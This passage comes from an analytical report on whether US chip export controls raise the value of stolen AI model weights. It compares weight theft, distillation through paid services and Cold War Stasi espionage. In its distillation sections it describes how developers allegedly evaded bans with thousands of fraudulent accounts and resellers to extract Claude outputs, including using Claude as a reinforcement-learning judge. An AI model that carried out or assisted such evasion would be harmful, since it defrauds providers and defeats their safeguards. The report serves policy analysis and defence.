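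Beijing's reluctance to let companies use American chips seems to apply mainly to data centres in China. Chinese companies kept renting Blackwells in South-East Asia while Beijing restricted imports of H200s, which suggests that it is protecting Huawei and other domestic suppliers from competition at home but is willing to let companies use American chips abroad.

The effect of export controls on the value of stolen weights depends partly on what caused the chip shortage. Any part of the shortage that Beijing chose would continue even if Washington lifted every restriction, so it is not an effect of the controls. A government that turns away chips it could buy is also probably not desperate enough to steal a model just because its companies are short of compute. Approving imports would be an easier way to relieve the shortage, as long as American licences remain available and Nvidia is willing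 to sell.

Washington may be gaining more control over the shortage. If Nvidia's halt lasts and the bureau refuses most licences for foreign data centres, Beijing will have fewer ways to ease the shortage by changing its policy. Tang and Tran warn that closing off rental could push companies towards smuggling. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium forecasts a 17-fold American lead in 2030 if Chinese factories expand slowly and a fivefold lead if they do well.

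### Russia, North Korea and criminal groups

The controls also cover Russia and North Korea, but neither was about to train a frontier model. Russian companies such as Yandex and Sberbank have trained language models well below the frontier, and North Korea has no known project near the required scale. Criminal groups are even less likely to train a frontier model. The controls therefore do not lead any of the three to steal a model instead of training one.

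Controls can still make a stolen model harder for these thieves to run, but not much harder if they only need it for a small job. Renting 32 H100s at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $58,000 a month. North Korea could easily afford that. The FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A criminal gang could cover the rent with the money from one successful extortion.

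Finding a safe place to run the model would be harder. Russia could use chips it already has or smuggle in a few servers. Most gangs would have to rent servers and, like any thief who puts stolen weights on someone else's machine, would risk discovery. A gang unwilling to take that risk could sell the weights to a government with its own chips.

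## What developers short of chips have done so far

No developer short of chips is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. American companies and agencies say Chinese developers have instead trained their own models on answers collected from American models on a very large scale.

### The record on weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It presumably leaves out the Meta and Mistral leaks, which RAND counted, because the people who leaked those weights already had copies. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still described theft as a possibility. The accusations American agencies made that September concern models' answers, not their weights.

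This lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights. The owner still has its copy after a theft, so it may not notice, and a thief who runs the model at home has good reason to keep quiet. A company that discovers the loss may not want to tell its customers and investors. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) quotes a 2011 claim by the security firm McAfee that every sizeable company with valuable secrets had been or soon would be compromised, and that the great majority of victims rarely found out. McAfee sold protection against such break-ins, so it had a motive to exaggerate. But East Germany's foreign intelligence service received technical secrets from nearly 3,000 sources in the West between 1968 and 1989, and West Germany exposed few of them at the time.

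The more often thefts become public, the more reassuring a lack of reports is. Suppose someone starts the year thinking there is a 20% chance of a theft. A year without news should lower that estimate to 11% if half of all thefts become public within the year, but only to 18% if one in ten does.

Distillation is easier to detect than weight theft because every request passes through the provider's servers. The public record may therefore overstate how common distillation is relative to theft.

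### Copying through paid services

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

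The developers wanted more than answers for their models to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which let Claude act as the judge in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

Seven months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) extended the accusation to six companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

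| Company | What the agencies say it took | Anthropic's count of exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, writing, legal and agent skills, for R1 and V3 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning, for Kimi models | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Software engineering and customer service dialogue, for Qwen | None given |
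| StepFun | Coding and agent skills, for Step 4 | None given |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and output from Claude | None given |

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say it significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model, but they give no figure for either saving in their summary. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

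The agencies list Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, about half a year before either. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Training on Grok 4 and GPT-5 can't explain the performance of the original R1, which alarmed Washington by nearly matching OpenAI's o1.

The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot published K3 in July, weeks after Fable 5's release and brief suspension in June. If the agencies are right, Moonshot must have collected the data and trained on it quickly.

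It is unclear how much the copying improved the models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS notes that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek reportedly used to fine-tune R1. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for around 80%. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it got between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens from Claude, less than it used to fine-tune R1.

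### Whose chips do the work

Distillation through a paid service helps a developer short of chips because, as CNAS notes, American infrastructure generates the training data and the developer's own compute stays free for other work. A thief with stolen weights would have to generate the same data on its own chips.

This saving is modest for training data alone. On the assumptions used earlier for a model with 100 billion active weights, 1,000 H100s could generate 400 billion tokens in about nine days, and any large Chinese developer could spare that many chips for that long. Distillation helps the developer more by providing answers from a model better than its own, which stolen weights would also provide.

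The saving is larger when a company uses the American model for its daily work. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to develop its own software. MiniMax needed none of its own chips to run Claude, but if it had run stolen weights instead, it would have needed more chips as its engineers used more agents.

Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls because large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. But collecting answers requires hardly any chips, and training on them requires fairly few. Training a model with 100 billion active weights on all 400 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, or about a week on 1,000 H100s. China has hundreds of times that many chips despite the controls.

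Anthropic's argument is stronger for the rest of the process. A developer needs a good model of its own before it can learn much from a better one, and pre-training that model takes far more compute than distillation. Reinforcement learning on tasks written by Claude also takes many attempts, which the developer has to generate on its own chips. CNAS makes a similar case for keeping the controls, and adds that Chinese companies need chips to deploy the finished models.

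Anthropic also says that much of the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends on American models, so people are wrong to take it as proof that the controls have failed. That may be true, but it also means that the controls do less to limit the quality of the best model a Chinese thief could use without stealing one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because its customers could switch to the cheaper Chinese models.

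### Is distillation theft?

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) objects to calling distillation theft of a model, because distillers never get the weights or source code, only the kind of output any customer could get. Copyright fits poorly because an AI system cannot be an author, and distillation does not in itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and it is hard to argue that a company does this with answers it sells to the public.

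Sokhansanj thinks the companies most clearly break the law when they use false identities to get around a ban, which may violate US computer fraud law. He thinks policymakers should focus on that and find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it further.

Others readily describe distillation as theft. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP wrote in a joint report in November 2026 that Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls for trade restrictions followed by sanctions, though it accepts that the trade secret claim is legally uncertain. It also acknowledges the charge of hypocrisy, since American companies trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

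*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Replies from the accused companies to the 2026 charges are hard to find, but some people in Chinese AI seem to accept part of the criticism. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts".

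Companies have faced few consequences for distillation so far. Just Security describes the expected penalty as "near-zero", because a company that gets caught loses some accounts and opens new ones. Stealing weights means breaking into a guarded system, and a failed attempt has more serious consequences. To choose theft, a developer would need to expect much more from the weights than from distillation.

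That could change if providers' defences improve. The three agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copier trains on worse data. If this works, distillation will become a poorer alternative to stealing weights, and stolen weights will be worth more.

### Did the chip shortage cause the copying?

CNAS describes three ways in which China has tried to overcome chip controls: distillation, industrial espionage, and getting more compute by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making them at home. Just Security describes distillation as the latest in a series of adaptations to American restrictions. A shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive, but it is also cheap and useful for developers with plenty of chips.

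The best evidence that developers with plenty of chips also distill other companies' models comes from xAI, which trained the very large Grok models. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Musk did not say how much xAI had copied, so Chinese companies may have copied far more, as Sokhansanj thinks some of them did.

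The timing doesn't settle the question either. The chip controls began in October 2022, but the earliest campaigns in these accounts date from 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. By the end of that year Washington had tightened the controls, but OpenAI had also released its first reasoning model, which gave other developers a new skill to copy. In the one campaign that Anthropic watched as it happened, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

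If chip scarcity were the main cause of copying, the companies with the fewest chips should copy the most, but the available evidence doesn't seem to fit that pattern. Outsiders don't know exactly how many chips each company has. However, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, which should have made it harder for Zhipu than for its rivals to buy American chips. Yet Anthropic's February 2026 report named three companies that were not on the list, and did not name Zhipu. Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud providers, is also among the accused. This evidence is weak, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and a blacklisted company may still be able to rent chips.

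A shortage of training data could also explain the copying. CNAS notes that fewer companies in China than in the United States supply expert-written examples and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Claude can supply both, so a developer short of such data would have a reason to distill even if it could buy every chip it wanted.

CNAS also explains why the effect of distillation is hard to measure. A proper experiment would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' data nor their unfinished models. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because programming is easier to copy or because Chinese developers care more about it.

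A sudden change in the supply of chips would be a better test. The relaxation of January 2026 did not provide one, because hardly any H200s reached China before August. The November rule might, since Chinese companies could lose many of their rented chips in February 2027. If they then copied much more while American developers did not, scarcity would be a more convincing explanation. But better detection could also increase the number of known campaigns.

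### East Germany under embargo

The best measurement of what stolen technology is worth to an embargoed country comes from the Cold War. Western governments restricted exports of weapons technology to the communist bloc, and later also exports of computers and other civilian goods with military uses. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, recruited engineers and other employees of Western companies to supply what the country could not buy.

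In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the economists Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated the effect from the Stasi's own records, using a database of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that survived the fall of the regime by luck. They used the Stasi's keywords to assign most of these items to 16 industrial sectors (Glitz and Meyersson 2017, working paper). They then tested whether sectors that received more information over three years, relative to their output, caught up faster with West Germany over the next three. They measured the gap by total factor productivity, the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

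Sectors that received more stolen information caught up faster. A typical increase in the flow of information (one standard deviation) narrowed the productivity gap by about 7 percentage points. The Stasi might have sent more spies to sectors that were about to catch up anyway, so the economists repeated the analysis using only sources already active in 1970, and then using the loss of productive sources. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. They also checked whether the stolen information was linked to how productivity in 18 other developed countries compared with West Germany's, and found no link overall.

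The published version concludes that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The working paper had estimated less than half as much, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

### What the embargo did to the value of secrets

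Glitz and Meyersson call East German industrial espionage largely a response to the embargo, and say that the country relied more on spying as the restrictions tightened in the 1980s. The Stasi's records fit this fairly well. The yearly flow of information fell to 6,740 items in 1979 and then rose to 15,658 in 1988. But the recovery began the year before Ronald Reagan, who accelerated the restrictions, took office, and East Germany had already decided in the 1970s to become a leader in computers. The dates therefore fit either the embargo or this earlier ambition as an explanation, and the evidence on distillation is ambiguous in the same way.

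The economists also tested whether stolen information was worth more in sectors that had more trouble importing. They divided the sectors into four groups by how far East German imports fell short of West German ones, relative to output. The estimated benefits did not differ significantly between the groups, and the group with the largest shortfall had the lowest estimate.

The economists' explanation involves two effects similar to those of chip controls. When a factory can't import a technology, stolen plans are more valuable because the factory has no other way to get the technology. But the plans are also less useful without the foreign machines and parts that go with them. In East Germany these effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. The evidence is indirect, because the economists compared total imports rather than imports of the specific goods under embargo.

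Electronics was the Stasi's main target, accounting for about two thirds of the items that the economists could assign to a sector. Even so, the productivity gap in electronics widened from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have reached 562% without espionage. The historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted by OODA Loop, says that East Germany used espionage to copy a 1960s IBM computer but later "hit a wall" when it tried to make an advanced memory chip.

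Most of what the Stasi stole was closer to a training recipe than to a file of weights, because East German factories still had to make the product. A stolen model is already finished, so East Germany's experience in electronics is a better guide to how well a thief would build the next model than to how well it could use the stolen one.

Chinese AI developers may be better placed to use what they steal. Espionage helped East Germany most in sectors already close to the West German level, probably because their engineers could understand and apply the information. Chinese developers are only months behind. But espionage also reduced East Germany's own patenting, which suggests it displaced research. Meyersson, in a press article that OODA Loop excerpts, calls espionage "a way to keep up" rather than a way to become a world leader.

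*Out of Sight*, by the historian Zatlin, uses the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the Stasi's most capable spies, to question its operational success and economic relevance. A single case can't overturn an estimate based on 16 sectors over two decades, but it shows that spying could waste a lot of effort. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and the economists found that a small number of such items produced most of the benefit.

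Espionage was also cheap. The foreign intelligence service's operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks a year. The Stasi estimated the yearly benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks, roughly 20 times the budget at the unofficial exchange rate. Even if the Stasi overstated this benefit several times over, East Germany would have had good reason to spy without an embargo.

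### What modern espionage has gained China

Kao and Tadepalli studied 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American companies between 1995 and 2024. China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40%. Failed attempts had no such effect, which suggests the thefts caused the losses. Over ten years, American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60%, but Chinese exports in those sectors did not grow overall.

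East Germany, by contrast, gained from its spying without measurably harming West German productivity. The two Germanies sold to largely separate markets, while Chinese and American companies often compete for the same customers. Exports are an imperfect measure of China's gain because they leave out domestic sales and military use. Still, the results show that a theft can cause the victim large losses without making the thief's industry more successful abroad.
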